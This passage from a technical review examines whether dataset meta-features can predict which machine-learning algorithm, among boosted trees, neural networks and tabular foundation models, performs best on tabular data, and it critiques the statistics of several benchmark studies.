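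On the 98 datasets where nearly all of the 19 algorithms finished, 18 algorithms came first at least once and 13 came last at least once. CatBoost had the best mean rank by accuracy, at 5.5.

McElfresh and colleagues also compared the performance gap between the best neural network and the best boosted-tree program, both with default settings, to the gain from lightly tuning CatBoost. On about a third of the datasets, tuning CatBoost made more difference than choosing the better family. A meta-feature that predicts the winning family has little practical use for those datasets.

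They nevertheless looked for such meta-features, using pymfe to compute 965 of them. For each dataset, they took the log loss of the best neural network minus that of the best boosted-tree program, after rescaling, so a positive difference means that the trees did better. These meta-features were among those most strongly correlated with it:

| Meta-feature | Correlation with the trees' advantage |
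|---|---|
| Number of rows (log) | 0.63 |
| Rows per attribute | 0.55 |
| Median correlation between attributes and classes (log) | −0.41 |
| Share of rows in the rarest class (log) | −0.35 |

Trees therefore tended to do relatively well on large datasets and on those with a rare class. The first two results are not independent, because both meta-features depend on the number of rows.

McElfresh and colleagues also concluded that trees do better on "irregular" datasets, by which they mainly meant datasets with skewed or heavy-tailed attributes. The evidence for this is weaker: the skewness of a dataset's most skewed attribute had a correlation of 0.25 with CatBoost's advantage over ResNet, one of the better neural networks, and 0.29 with XGBoost's advantage over ResNet.

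### How well did they predict the winner?

McElfresh and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the winning family from the meta-features, holding out one dataset each time. A tree with a single split was right 54% of the time. Trees with up to three levels of splits reached 60%, and the best depth limit gave 68%. XGBoost, which combined hundreds of meta-features, reached 74%.

They did not report how often a constant guess would have been right, but their accuracy results allow a rough estimate. Boosted trees alone reached the top score on 42% of the datasets, and neural networks alone on 30%, so always guessing boosted trees would be right about 58% of the time on datasets where only one of the two families reached the top. XGBoost probably beat that rate, but the simple, readable trees did not clearly beat it.

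The 54% accuracy from a single split is surprisingly low, given the correlation of 0.63 between the trees' advantage and the number of rows. If the trees' advantage and log size followed a joint normal distribution, splitting the datasets at the median size would predict the winner about 72% of the time. The gap could arise if trees won by large margins on some of the largest datasets while the winner varied on the rest. Large margins raise the correlation, but accuracy counts every win equally.

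### Ten folds are not ten datasets

For several algorithms, McElfresh and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the correlation between a meta-feature and the algorithm's performance. For example, the interval for the correlation between CatBoost's log loss and how noisy the attributes are is 0.25 to 0.34. These intervals are too narrow for a sample of 176 datasets.

They calculated the intervals with Fisher's transformation,

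z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation. With n independent points, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The middle of CatBoost's interval is z = 0.305. With 176 points the standard error is 0.076, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.42. With 1,760 points the standard error is 0.024 and the interval is 0.25 to 0.34, exactly as published.

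They therefore seem to have counted each dataset's ten folds as separate points. Some of their other correlations do include all ten splits, according to their captions. But as with TabArena, the folds of one dataset are not independent, and they add almost no information about other datasets.

The mistake doesn't affect all the findings equally. With 176 points, the interval for the correlation of 0.63 is still 0.53 to 0.71, so chance can't explain it. The skewness results are much less secure. They come from the 133 datasets on which four leading algorithms all finished, and their correlations of 0.25 and 0.29 fall short of the roughly 0.34 needed to pass a Bonferroni correction for 965 meta-features. Averaging over folds before calculating the correlations might have raised them somewhat, since noise in single folds pulls correlations towards zero.

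### Why would size favour trees?

A correlation that is not due to chance can still mislead if a third property, called a confounder, affects both variables. Large datasets differ from small ones in many ways, and in this study one of these differences came from the experiment itself.

Some neural networks ran out of time or memory. SAINT finished on only 138 of the 176 datasets and NODE on 141, while XGBoost and ResNet finished on 174. All the algorithms finished on the 57 smallest datasets, so the failures were on larger ones. The best neural network on a large dataset was therefore often the best of fewer candidates.

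This matters because the best of many is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose each neural network's error on a dataset is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 20%. The lowest error averages 10.9% among ten networks and 11.7% among five. If five of the ten fail to produce a result on large datasets, the family's lowest error is on average 0.8 percentage points higher there, even though the other five are no less accurate on large datasets than on small ones.

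A comparison between two fixed algorithms avoids this problem. On the 133 datasets, the correlation between log dataset size and CatBoost's advantage over ResNet was only 0.14, compared with 0.63 for the best of each family. The missing runs may not explain the whole difference, because leaving out 43 datasets also narrows the range of sizes, which lowers correlations. Still, 0.14 is a very weak correlation. Repeating the main calculation with only the algorithms that finished on every dataset would show how much of the 0.63 remains.

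Neural networks also differ in how their performance relative to boosted trees changes with dataset size. CatBoost did better than a network called TabNet on datasets of up to about 1,500 rows, but the two performed similarly on larger ones. CatBoost and SAINT, another network, performed about equally on small datasets, and CatBoost did better on large ones. McElfresh and colleagues advise users to compare individual algorithms rather than rely on general trends about algorithm families.

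Jiang and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size in 2026, when they compared three boosted-tree programs, several neural networks and TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model, on 1,815 datasets. The datasets on which a neural network did best averaged 8,260 rows, compared with 6,144 for those on which boosted trees did best. But the study used default settings and a single split of each dataset, and it limited each boosted-tree model to 100 trees, which may be too few for a large dataset. As in 2023, the result depends on how the experimenters set up each family of algorithms.

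### Is it really the skewness?

Skewness seems more consistent, because Jiang and colleagues also found that boosted trees won on datasets with more skewed attributes. The mean absolute skewness was 0.80 where trees were best and 0.65 where neural networks were. The usual explanation is that a tree uses only the order of an attribute's values. A split between incomes of 40,000 and 50,000 works the same whether the highest income is 60,000 or 60 million. A neural network multiplies the income by a weight, so an extreme value can dominate the sum.

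However, Jiang and colleagues clipped extreme values and applied quantile scaling to the numerical attributes before running any of the models. Quantile scaling replaces each value with one based on its rank, which removes most skewness. The neural networks therefore also worked with rank-based values, so their disadvantage on skewed datasets must have some other cause.

McElfresh and colleagues also tried quantile scaling on 36 hard datasets. With scaling, ResNet's mean rank by log loss worsened from 9.9 to 10.4 and SAINT's from 10.5 to 11.7. XGBoost's hardly changed, as one would expect of a tree-based algorithm. If skewed attributes were the reason that neural networks lost, scaling should have helped them.

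These tests don't rule out an effect of skewness on other neural networks. Scaling also discards information about distances, which may offset any benefit it brings. But skewness is probably at least partly a sign of some other property. For example, tables of money, counts and durations tend to have skewed attributes, and they may share other properties that suit trees.

### Three ways of altering the data

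A more direct way to find out why one algorithm beats another is to change a property of the data and see whether the gap changes. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, did this. Their suite had 45 datasets, and they limited training sets to 10,000 rows for the main experiments. They tried about 400 settings for each algorithm on each dataset, and tree-based models did better than neural networks on average at every tuning budget.

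They then altered the classification datasets in three ways, using only numerical attributes. First they smoothed the targets in the training data, replacing each row's target with a weighted average over nearby rows. On the eight-row dataset from earlier, where the values 4 and 5 have their classes the wrong way round, a simple version might give each neighbour half the weight of the row itself:

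| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothed target | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The reversal at 4 and 5 has disappeared, so no algorithm can learn it. This does no harm if the reversal was only noise, but if it also holds for new rows, an algorithm that would have learned it becomes less accurate.

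Grinsztajn and colleagues found that a small amount of smoothing markedly reduced the tree models' accuracy but barely affected the neural networks. The trees must have been using sharp local patterns that also held in the test data, and the neural networks can't have been using them much. This fits the inductive bias of each family, since a tree's predictions can jump at any threshold, while neural networks tend to learn gradual changes first.

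In the second alteration, Grinsztajn and colleagues varied the number of uninformative attributes. They ranked the attributes by their importance in a random forest. Removing the least important half hardly affected boosted trees, so typical tables seem to contain many attributes that contribute little. Removing these attributes narrowed the gap between ResNet and the trees, while adding columns of random numbers widened it. FT-Transformer, another type of neural network, was less affected by the extra columns than ResNet was.

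The third alteration was to rotate the data, which mixes the attributes together without losing any information. With two attributes, a rotation by 45 degrees turns income a and age b into

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

With the original columns, a tree could apply the rule "a is greater than 5" with one split. With the new columns, the rule becomes "u + v is greater than 7.07", a diagonal boundary that a tree can only approximate with many small steps. ResNet starts by computing weighted sums of all the columns, so it can learn the rule as easily as before.

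After random rotations, the order of the algorithms reversed. ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, the tree models fell below the neural networks, and FT-Transformer, which first processes each attribute separately, fell below ResNet. The original columns of a table, such as age or weight, usually mean something on their own, and trees benefit from this.

The rotation also helps to explain the result for random columns. An algorithm that is unaffected by rotation can't take advantage of noise being confined to certain columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of training rows such an algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant attributes. When they removed the least useful half of the attributes before rotating, the other algorithms lost less accuracy from the rotation.

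### Why this is better evidence than a correlation

The datasets in a correlation may differ in hundreds of ways, but Grinsztajn and colleagues compared each dataset with a changed copy of itself, as did the 2018 researchers who altered datasets to test meta-features. A rotated dataset has the same rows, classes and information as the original, so if a different algorithm wins, the rotation is the cause.

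This doesn't show how much each property contributes to the differences between natural datasets. Real tables aren't randomly rotated. The rotation experiment shows that trees depend on meaningful columns, but if nearly all real tables have such columns, this property can't explain why trees win on one table and lose on another.

The choice of datasets also affects how widely the results apply. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded datasets on which a linear model or a single tree did almost as well as more elaborate models, which probably removed many with smooth, simple targets. The remaining targets were therefore irregular partly because of this selection. They also used a random forest to rank the attributes, so the ones they removed were those that were useless to trees, which may not be exactly the ones that hinder neural networks.

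The word "irregular" has also caused some confusion. In the 2022 experiment it describes a target that changes abruptly as the attributes change, but in the 2023 comparison it mostly describes the distribution of the attributes themselves. A dataset can be irregular in one sense and not the other. Jiang and colleagues say that their result for skewness agrees with the 2022 finding, but skewed attributes can't be the reason the trees won in 2022, because Grinsztajn and colleagues had transformed every attribute to a bell shape before training the neural networks.

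### The same question on TabArena

In May 2026, Herre and colleagues looked for meta-features that explain performance differences between model families on TabArena's 51 datasets, and avoided several of the earlier problems. For each fold, they picked the model with the lowest validation error in each family, so the test rows did not affect the choice. They rescaled the test errors so that the best model scored 0 and the median model 1, then averaged the difference between the families over all folds to get one number per dataset. If the chosen neural networks had an average rescaled error of 0.5 and the chosen tree models 0.2, the gap was 0.3.

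They compared neural networks with tree-based models, foundation models with all others, and TabICLv2 with TabPFN-2.6, two of the strongest foundation models. They also made three comparisons between older and newer versions of the same models. Only two of the hundreds of associations they tested remained significant, as an earlier section described, and neither concerned the comparison between neural networks and trees.

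The strongest correlation between any meta-feature and the performance gap between neural networks and trees was −0.39, with a p-value of 0.009 before correction and 0.87 after. The number of rows isn't among the ten meta-features listed as having the strongest correlations, the weakest of which is −0.31. Size therefore had a much weaker relationship with the trees' advantage than in 2023.

With only 51 datasets, this analysis can rule out only strong relationships. A correlation has to reach about 0.50 to remain significant after the correction. A sample of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.63 with size about 90% of the time, but a true correlation of 0.3 with a meta-feature only about 5% of the time. The failure to confirm the 2023 result for skewness is therefore only weak evidence against it. TabArena also covers a narrower range of sizes, from 748 to 150,000 rows, and its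 neural networks are newer and better tuned, so size may still matter outside that range or for older networks.

Herre and colleagues adjusted the two associations that survived for five basic properties: the number of rows, the number of columns, the ratio of columns to rows, the share of categorical attributes and the share of attributes with missing values. Both associations were about as strong as before. This makes confounding by size unlikely, but it doesn't rule out confounding by properties left out of the adjustment.

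They also tested whether meta-features could predict the winner on a held-out dataset. The table gives the number of correct predictions out of 51.

| Basis for the prediction | Neural networks or trees | Foundation models or others | TabICLv2 or TabPFN-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more frequent winner | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| Five basic properties | 24 | 41 | 23 |
| All 277 meta-features | 24 | 39 | 23 |
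| The surviving meta-feature | none survived | 39 | 39 |

The meta-features gave no useful guidance on whether to choose neural networks or trees. They did worse than a constant guess, although 24 and 28 are too close for the difference to mean much.

In the comparison between foundation models and other models, the surviving meta-feature was the skewness of the attributes' entropies, which is high when a few attributes have unusually high entropy. Foundation models tended to lead by less on such datasets. Using the meta-feature to predict the size of the gap reduced the average error slightly, from 0.241 to 0.217. But it didn't help predict the winner, presumably because foundation models won most of the time.

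Only the comparison between TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 produced a useful prediction, and even there the count of 39 correct answers is optimistic, as explained earlier. Adding the five basic properties lowered the count to 33, which shows that even a few extra meta-features can make predictions worse with so few datasets.

### Noise columns and near-copies

The meta-feature in that comparison measures how well a typical attribute predicts another, and TabICLv2 did relatively well on datasets where it was high. The details of Herre and colleagues' experiment with added noise columns, mentioned earlier, help to explain why. Each artificial dataset had 400 training rows and 1,200 test rows. Three attributes, drawn from bell-shaped distributions, determined the probability of class 1:

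p = σ(1.5x₁ − 1.1x₂ + 0.8x₃ + 0.6x₁x₂),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

In one test they added up to 765 columns of independent noise, and in another they made the noise columns near-copies of a single noise column. They then repeated the experiment with useful attributes in place of noise. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over five runs.

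| Attributes | How well attributes predict each other | TabICLv2 | TabPFN-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 useful | 0.015 | 0.858 | 0.854 |
| 3 useful, 765 independent noise | 0.015 | 0.729 | 0.849 |
| 3 useful, 765 near-copies of one noise column | 0.862 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| 768 useful and independent | 0.015 | 0.658 | 0.723 |
| 768 useful, near-copies of 48 | 0.015 | 0.809 | 0.780 |

Adding independent noise columns lowered TabICLv2's score by 0.129 and TabPFN-2.6's by 0.005, while adding near-copies of columns left a gap of 0.006 between the two models. TabICLv2 also fell behind when all 768 columns were useful and independent, so irrelevant columns aren't the whole problem. TabICLv2 seems to have trouble with many columns that vary independently.

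The test also reveals a weakness of the meta-feature, which was 0.015 in three cases with different results. TabICLv2 was slightly ahead with three attributes, far behind when 765 noise columns were added, and ahead with the near-copies of 48 attributes. In the last case, each attribute had 16 versions, so a given column had only 15 near-copies among the other 767, and the median pair was still unrelated. The meta-feature happened to be related to the relevant property in TabArena, but it doesn't measure that property directly. An estimate of how many columns vary independently might do better.

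This is the only case in the study where a correlation, a prediction and an experiment all agree, and the explanation is plausible. But the experiment is extreme. It uses almost twice as many columns as training rows, whereas every dataset in TabArena has at least twice as many rows as columns, so the effect on ordinary tables may be smaller.

### What foundation models have changed

In the 2023 comparison by McElfresh and colleagues, the first TabPFN came second to CatBoost in mean rank by accuracy and first by log loss, even though they gave it at most 3,000 training rows from each dataset. They left it out of their comparison of neural networks with boosted trees because it works so differently from other neural networks.

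A tabular foundation model takes a new table's training rows as input, along with the row to predict. Its inductive bias depends largely on its pre-training data, which is often artificial, so developers can change the bias between versions. In 2022, adding columns of random numbers hurt ResNet much more than it hurt trees. In Herre and colleagues' experiment, adding 765 such columns barely affected TabPFN-2.6. Sensitivity to noise columns therefore no longer distinguishes neural networks in general from trees, although some networks have this weakness.

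Developers have also worked on skewed attributes. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, the company behind the TabPFN models, describes an encoding that ranks each value among the training values in its column. Incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 900,000 become 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and their logarithms would give the same four numbers. The model also receives the original values on a standardised scale, so it can use both the order and the distances. If skewness was a reason to prefer trees, it should matter less for a model like this.

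By September 2026, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a foundation model with default settings or an automated system that tunes and combines models. The choice between neural networks and boosted trees therefore matters less for tables like TabArena's, where a foundation model is usually the best first choice. Foundation models' limits on table size have also risen quickly since TabPFNv2, and TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows and 6,000 attributes.

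TabPFNv2 had the best average rank in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, but it was best on only 34.5% of the datasets. Ordinary neural networks were best on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. The comparison favours neural networks and boosted trees, because the best result from several models counted for each, while TabPFNv2 was a single model. It also predates the current foundation models.

*TabBioMed* (2026), a specialised suite of 94 biomedical datasets, adds another exception. It compares 21 models and relates 30 meta-features to the results of four model families. Simple classical methods were more competitive on datasets with many attributes relative to the number of rows, which are common in medicine. With 180 correlations, about nine would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but this pattern is plausible because flexible models can easily overfit such data.

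Foundation models are still most clearly weak on large datasets and on datasets whose test rows differ systematically from the training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes temporal datasets, where the test rows come from a later period, and grouped datasets, where they come from a new group, such as another hospital. In June 2026, openly available foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned conventional methods did better on large or grouped datasets.

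According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on BeyondArena three months later. But tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still had the best results on large, temporal and grouped datasets, ahead of boosted trees. The result on large datasets reverses the 2023 conclusion that they favour trees, though Prior Labs warns that results for subsets with few datasets are imprecise.

Size is a confounder here too, because many of the temporal datasets are also large. When Prior Labs looked only at datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best other methods on temporal and grouped data. Much of its apparent weakness on temporal data may therefore be due to dataset size. The result for grouped data is less certain, because Prior Labs departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure on some of those datasets by giving its own models each row's group membership.

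None of pymfe's 105 measures can show whether a model will have to predict for a new hospital. The same table of patients can need different algorithms depending on whether the model will be used for future patients at the hospital that recorded the data or for patients at a new one.

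## Can meta-features pick the best algorithm for a new dataset?

A selector is a rule that uses a dataset's meta-features to choose an algorithm for it. Without meta-features, one can still use the same algorithm for every new dataset, the one with the best average score on past datasets. Researchers call this the single best algorithm. A selector is worth having only if it beats the single best algorithm on datasets not used to build the selector.

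### How much of the gap does a selector close?

An oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks the best algorithm for each dataset. Nobody can use one on new data, but researchers who have run every algorithm on every dataset can work out afterwards how well it would have done. No selector with the same portfolio can have a lower mean error. *Unsupervised Multi-kernel Learning for Automated Algorithm Selection* (2026) measures where a selector lies between the two:

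gap closed = (error of single best − error of selector) / (error of single best − error of oracle).

Suppose the single best algorithm has a mean error of 0.15, the oracle 0.12 and the selector 0.14. The selector closes 0.01/0.03, or one third, of the gap. A selector with an error of 0.16 would score minus one third, which is worse than always using the single best algorithm.

The selector that Muñoz, Yan and colleagues built from their map of regression datasets closes 1.4% of the gap in mean error if the baseline is gradient boosting. But AdaBoost had a lower mean error than gradient boosting, so it is the right baseline. With AdaBoost as the baseline, the selector closes −51% of the gap, which means its mean error was higher than AdaBoost's.

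Part of the gap may also be impossible to close because it comes from chance. Suppose two algorithms are equally good on every dataset, but the measured error of each varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lower of the two measured errors is on average about 0.006 below the true value, so an oracle that picks it looks better than either algorithm. If the whole gap is 0.03, chance accounts for about a fifth of it.

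Many studies report how often a selector names the best algorithm, which can mislead because some wrong choices raise the error much more than others. For example, a selector could pick the best algorithm on nine of ten datasets but, on the tenth, pick one whose error is 0.30 above the lowest available. Its average excess error would be 0.03. Another selector could be right on only four of the ten but never exceed the lowest error by more than 0.01, so its average excess error would be at most 0.006.

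A selector that learns only which algorithm won on each past dataset can't tell whether the others did almost as well or much worse. The selector in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead predicts a performance score for every algorithm and picks the highest. The method in *Unsupervised Multi-kernel Learning for Automated Algorithm Selection* groups problems by their meta-features alone, then gives each group the algorithm with the lowest mean cost on its training problems.

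Herre and colleagues point out that earlier studies often left out simple baselines, even when they tested on unseen datasets. Yet always guessing the same algorithm can be hard to beat. Herre and colleagues tried to predict whether TabPFN-2.6 or an earlier version, RealTabPFN v2.5, would do better on each of TabArena's 51 datasets. Always choosing the more frequent winner was right for 33 datasets. A model using five basic dataset properties was right for 31, and a model using all 277 meta-features was right for 29.

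### Regression looks predictable, classification does not

A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026), gave different answers for regression and classification. It compared 16 methods whose predictions people can follow, running nine regression methods on 137 datasets and seven classification methods on 79 datasets with two classes each. The methods included linear models, small decision trees, nearest neighbours, symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which use boosting to learn a curve for each attribute and add the curves up.

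The score on a regression dataset was R². For classification it was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the method finds. (It has nothing to do with the complexity measure F1.)

For each pair of methods, Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the difference between the two methods' scores on a dataset. Its inputs were seven meta-features for regression and eight for classification. They evaluated the predictions on held-out datasets, also using R². Here an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean difference, and a negative value means they are worse.

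In regression, R² was positive for all but a few pairs of similar methods, such as two linear models. The patterns mostly fit the methods' inductive biases. Nearest neighbours did badly on datasets with many attributes and few rows. Linear models did badly where the target was far from linear, and symbolic regression did well there.

In classification, R² was rarely above 0. Splitting the datasets in half by each meta-feature produced only one clear pattern. Where a single attribute separated the classes well, logistic regression did relatively better and ordinary decision trees relatively worse. This pattern is odd, since a tree needs only one split to use such an attribute.

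Billa and colleagues also predicted each dataset's difficulty, meaning the average score of all the methods on it. The predictions had an R² of 0.64 for regression and 0.28 for classification.

A predictable difference between two methods doesn't always help with selection, however. If one method always beats another, by anything from 0.02 to 0.50, a selector would pick it every time, even if a model could predict the size of its lead perfectly. Some of the predictable differences are probably of this kind, because the regression methods had a fairly stable order, with EBMs at the top. The most useful case is EBMs and symbolic regression, because their scores did not differ significantly overall, yet meta-features predicted some of the difference between them.

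The regression result also weakened when the test rows differed from the training rows. Billa and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving one quarter of the target's range out of training and testing only on that quarter. Meta-features then predicted the differences between algorithms less well, especially those between linear models and methods such as EBMs.

### Why might the two differ?

Billa and colleagues attribute the contrast to the different demands of the two tasks. A regression model has to fit the target's whole surface, so the wrong bias causes visible errors everywhere. A classifier has to put the boundary between overlapping classes in the right place and give sensible probabilities. They argue that how well it does both depends on details of each dataset that broad measures don't describe.

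This can only be part of the explanation. Two classifiers that give a row probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 make the same prediction, so very different models can have identical F1 scores. But Billa and colleagues also found no stable order of classifiers with the Brier score, which does distinguish 0.6 from 0.9.

The number of datasets may matter as much. In five-fold cross-validation, the random forest learned from about 110 datasets for regression and about 63 for classification. Repeating the regression analysis on random subsets of 79 datasets, to match the classification total, would show how much of the contrast remains.

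The classifiers' scores were also closer together, overlapping heavily except for EBMs, which were slightly better, and naive Bayes, which was worse. Small differences are harder to predict because noise makes up a larger share of them. Suppose the noise in a measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the true differences between two methods have a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest possible R² is 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.03²), or 0.92. If the true differences also have a standard deviation of 0.03, it is 0.50. A model trained on only 63 datasets will fall well short of that maximum, and its R² can easily be negative.

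All the classification datasets had two classes. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that differences between methods might be clearer on datasets with more classes, because some methods handle multiple classes directly while others have to split the problem into several two-class problems.

The choice of meta-features may also have favoured regression. The regression meta-features included L1, the error of a linear model, and S3, the error of a nearest-neighbour model. Three of the nine regression methods were plain linear models and a fourth was nearest neighbours, so L1 and S3 came close to measuring four of the scores directly. The classification meta-features included a nearest-neighbour error but no linear one. Adding L2, the error of a linear classifier, might have improved the predictions, at least for logistic regression.

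But more meta-features might not solve the problem. Even with hundreds of them, neither Herre and colleagues nor McElfresh and colleagues found a simple, reliable rule for choosing between neural networks and trees. The classifiers' scores also formed no clear groups when Billa and colleagues clustered them, with a silhouette width of 0.22, compared with 0.54 for regression. The lack of clear groups is only weak evidence that nothing can predict the scores, because they could change gradually with some property that nobody has measured.

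*TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests tabular foundation models on more than accuracy, suggests a different dividing line. It splits each model's score on a dataset into two parts:

score = average score of all models on the dataset + the model's deviation from that average.

A dataset's average score across models describes how hard it is, but selecting an algorithm requires only each model's deviation from that average. Meta-features predicted the averages much better than the deviations, in both classification and regression. They also predicted individual models' classification scores with an R² of 0.41 to 0.69, well above Billa and colleagues' 0.28 for difficulty, so difficulty in classification is not always hard to predict. The differences between models were hard to predict for both types of task, at least among models as similar as these.

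### Sibling problems in the training data

A selector can also score well because its test datasets are closely related to its training datasets. Suppose a collection includes ten tables from the same bank, one for each year, and boosted trees are best on all ten. If nine of them are in the training data, a selector can learn that tables with exactly 23 attributes suit boosted trees. This rule will be right about the tenth table, but only because it identifies the bank's tables. The number of attributes may have nothing to do with why boosted trees work on them. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training data.

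*The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (Petelin and Cenikj, 2025) showed how strong the effect can be for algorithms that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. The study used a standard suite of 24 functions, each with 15 variants. Most variants are shifted or slightly transformed copies of the original function, so the same algorithms tend to do well on every variant of a given function.

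They ran five optimisation algorithms 30 times on each of the 360 problems and trained random forests to predict how the algorithms would rank. They measured error as the share of algorithm pairs that a prediction put in the wrong order, so random guessing gives an error of about 0.5.

One random forest used 85 standard meta-features of optimisation problems. Another used 85 measures that Petelin and Cenikj designed to be useless for choosing an algorithm. They made each measure by sampling values of the function, applying a random transformation such as a sine or a square root, and taking a summary such as the median. The measures ignored where in the search space each value came from. A third random forest used only the function's identity, a number from 1 to 24.

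In their first test, every function had variants in both the training and the test data:

| Basis for the prediction | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 |
| Mean rank of each algorithm | 0.30 |
| 85 uninformative measures | 0.13 |
| 85 standard meta-features | 0.10 |
| Identity of the function | 0.05 |

The baseline here is the mean rank instead of the single best algorithm. The standard meta-features cut its error by two thirds, but the uninformative measures also cut it by more than half, and the function's identity did better than either. The identity is just a label, and it works only because the random forest was trained on how the algorithms rank on other variants of the same function.

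Petelin and Cenikj then held out all the variants of a function together, so the test function never appeared in training and knowing a function's identity no longer helped. Every method except random ordering had about the same error, and the standard meta-features did no better than the mean ranks.

This is strong evidence against the easier test, because a measure can pass it without containing anything useful about algorithms. It is weaker evidence against the standard meta-features, because holding out one function leaves only 23 others to learn from, however many variants each has. That may be too few to learn a general rule, even from good meta-features.

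Collections of tables have the same problem. The 2018 map of classification datasets contains duplicates, and *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection* uses datasets that share sources. Putting all the datasets from one source in the same fold fixes this.

The fair test depends on what the selector is for. If the bank only wants to know which algorithm to use on next year's table, it makes sense to train the selector on previous years' tables. But then the bank could use whichever algorithm worked last year, without computing any meta-features.

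### From one suite to another

Training on one suite and testing on another is even harder, because suites differ in how their curators collected or generated the problems. Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models*, did this with four suites of optimisation problems. One had 120 problems, five variants of each of the 24 functions that Petelin and Cenikj used. The others came from competitions in 2013 (27 problems), 2014 (30 problems) and 2015 (15 problems).

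They wanted to know whether one could tell in advance that a model would transfer. They described every problem by 64 meta-features and compared the suites with a statistic that is proportional to

2 × (mean distance between the suites) − (mean distance within one) − (mean distance within the other).

If both suites have the same distribution of meta-features, problems in different suites are about as far apart as problems in the same suite, and the result is close to 0. Random forests trained on each suite to predict how close an algorithm gets to a function's lowest value were then tested on the other suites.

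The suite with 120 problems differed significantly from all three competition suites. For two of the three algorithms, the models trained on it had larger errors on every competition suite than on their training data. For the third, the errors varied by suite. When models were trained on one competition suite and tested on another, the errors were mostly smaller, as the similarity of the suites' meta-features suggested.

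One exception involved the 2013 and 2014 suites, whose meta-features did not differ significantly. Models trained on the 2014 suite predicted the performance of two of the three algorithms well on the 2013 suite. Predictions for the third, CMA-ES, were much worse, and its performance did differ significantly between the suites. The suites must differ in something that affects CMA-ES and that the 64 meta-features apparently don't measure, so a model may not transfer even when the meta-features are similar.

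The comparison of suites also has two weaknesses. A suite of 15 problems is too small to show most differences in 64 meta-features. The result can depend on which suite is used for training, because Nikolikj and colleagues scaled the meta-features by their mean and spread in the training suite. The 2013 and 2015 suites differed significantly when they scaled by the 2013 suite (p = 0.005) but not when they scaled by the 2015 suite (p = 0.205).

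They also used a model's error on its own training data as the baseline. Random forests nearly always have lower error on their training data, so some increase in error on another suite would be normal even if the two suites were of the same kind.

A second experiment used five suites generated by the same method, and models trained on any one of them had small errors on the others. This is the easy case, and it rarely applies in practice. Someone with a new dataset can't be sure that it resembles the ones in a public repository.

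Predicting an algorithm's performance is also easier than choosing between algorithms. Nikolikj and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a selector trained on the 24 standard functions failed to generalise to another suite. *On the Structural (Dis)Agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent comparison of selectors based on several kinds of meta-features, some designed by hand and others learned by neural networks. On problems unlike those in the training data, none did better than always using the single best algorithm.

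### Auto-sklearn 2.0 and the fixed portfolio

The program Auto-sklearn automatically searches for a good pipeline (a combination of data preparation, learning algorithm and settings). The first version used meta-features to find past datasets similar to the new one and began its search with the pipelines that had worked best on them. Version 2.0 dropped this step and starts with the same short list of pipelines for every dataset.

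The pipelines on the list have to complement each other. Suppose three pipelines have these errors on four past datasets:

| Pipeline | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.160 |
| L | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.165 |
| M | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.205 |

K is the best pipeline on average, and L is second. But a list of K and L is no better than K alone, because L never beats K. With K and M on the list, choosing the better one for each dataset gives a mean error of 0.115. M is the most useful addition to K, even though it has the worst average. Similarly, some models in TabArena rarely do well but are sometimes irreplaceable.

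The program trains both K and M on a new dataset and keeps the one with the better score on held-out rows. This takes more computing time than training one pipeline, but the choice is based on measured performance instead of a prediction from meta-features.

*Auto-sklearn 2.0: The Next Generation*, the developers' account, explains that the pipelines on the list work best on widely varying datasets, large and small, so the search can begin directly. A fixed list also avoids meta-features that are slow to compute or undefined, and it doesn't require datasets with similar meta-features to suit the same pipelines.

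In *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*, Feurer and colleagues (2022) tested the new version on 39 datasets. It reduced the relative error by a factor of up to 4.5 and produced substantially better results in 10 minutes than the old version did in an hour. But the developers also changed how the program evaluates pipelines and divides its time among them, so these gains don't show how much the fixed list contributed.

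Alcobaça and de Carvalho made the comparison more directly by running random searches for up to ten hours on 40 held-out datasets and restricting the search in different ways. One search adapted Auto-sklearn 2.0's list, trying only the combinations of data preparation and classifier that had been best on at least one past dataset. After ten hours, its results did not differ significantly from those of an unrestricted search. Another search, which used landmarkers to find the most similar past dataset and tried only the combination that had been best there, did significantly worse.

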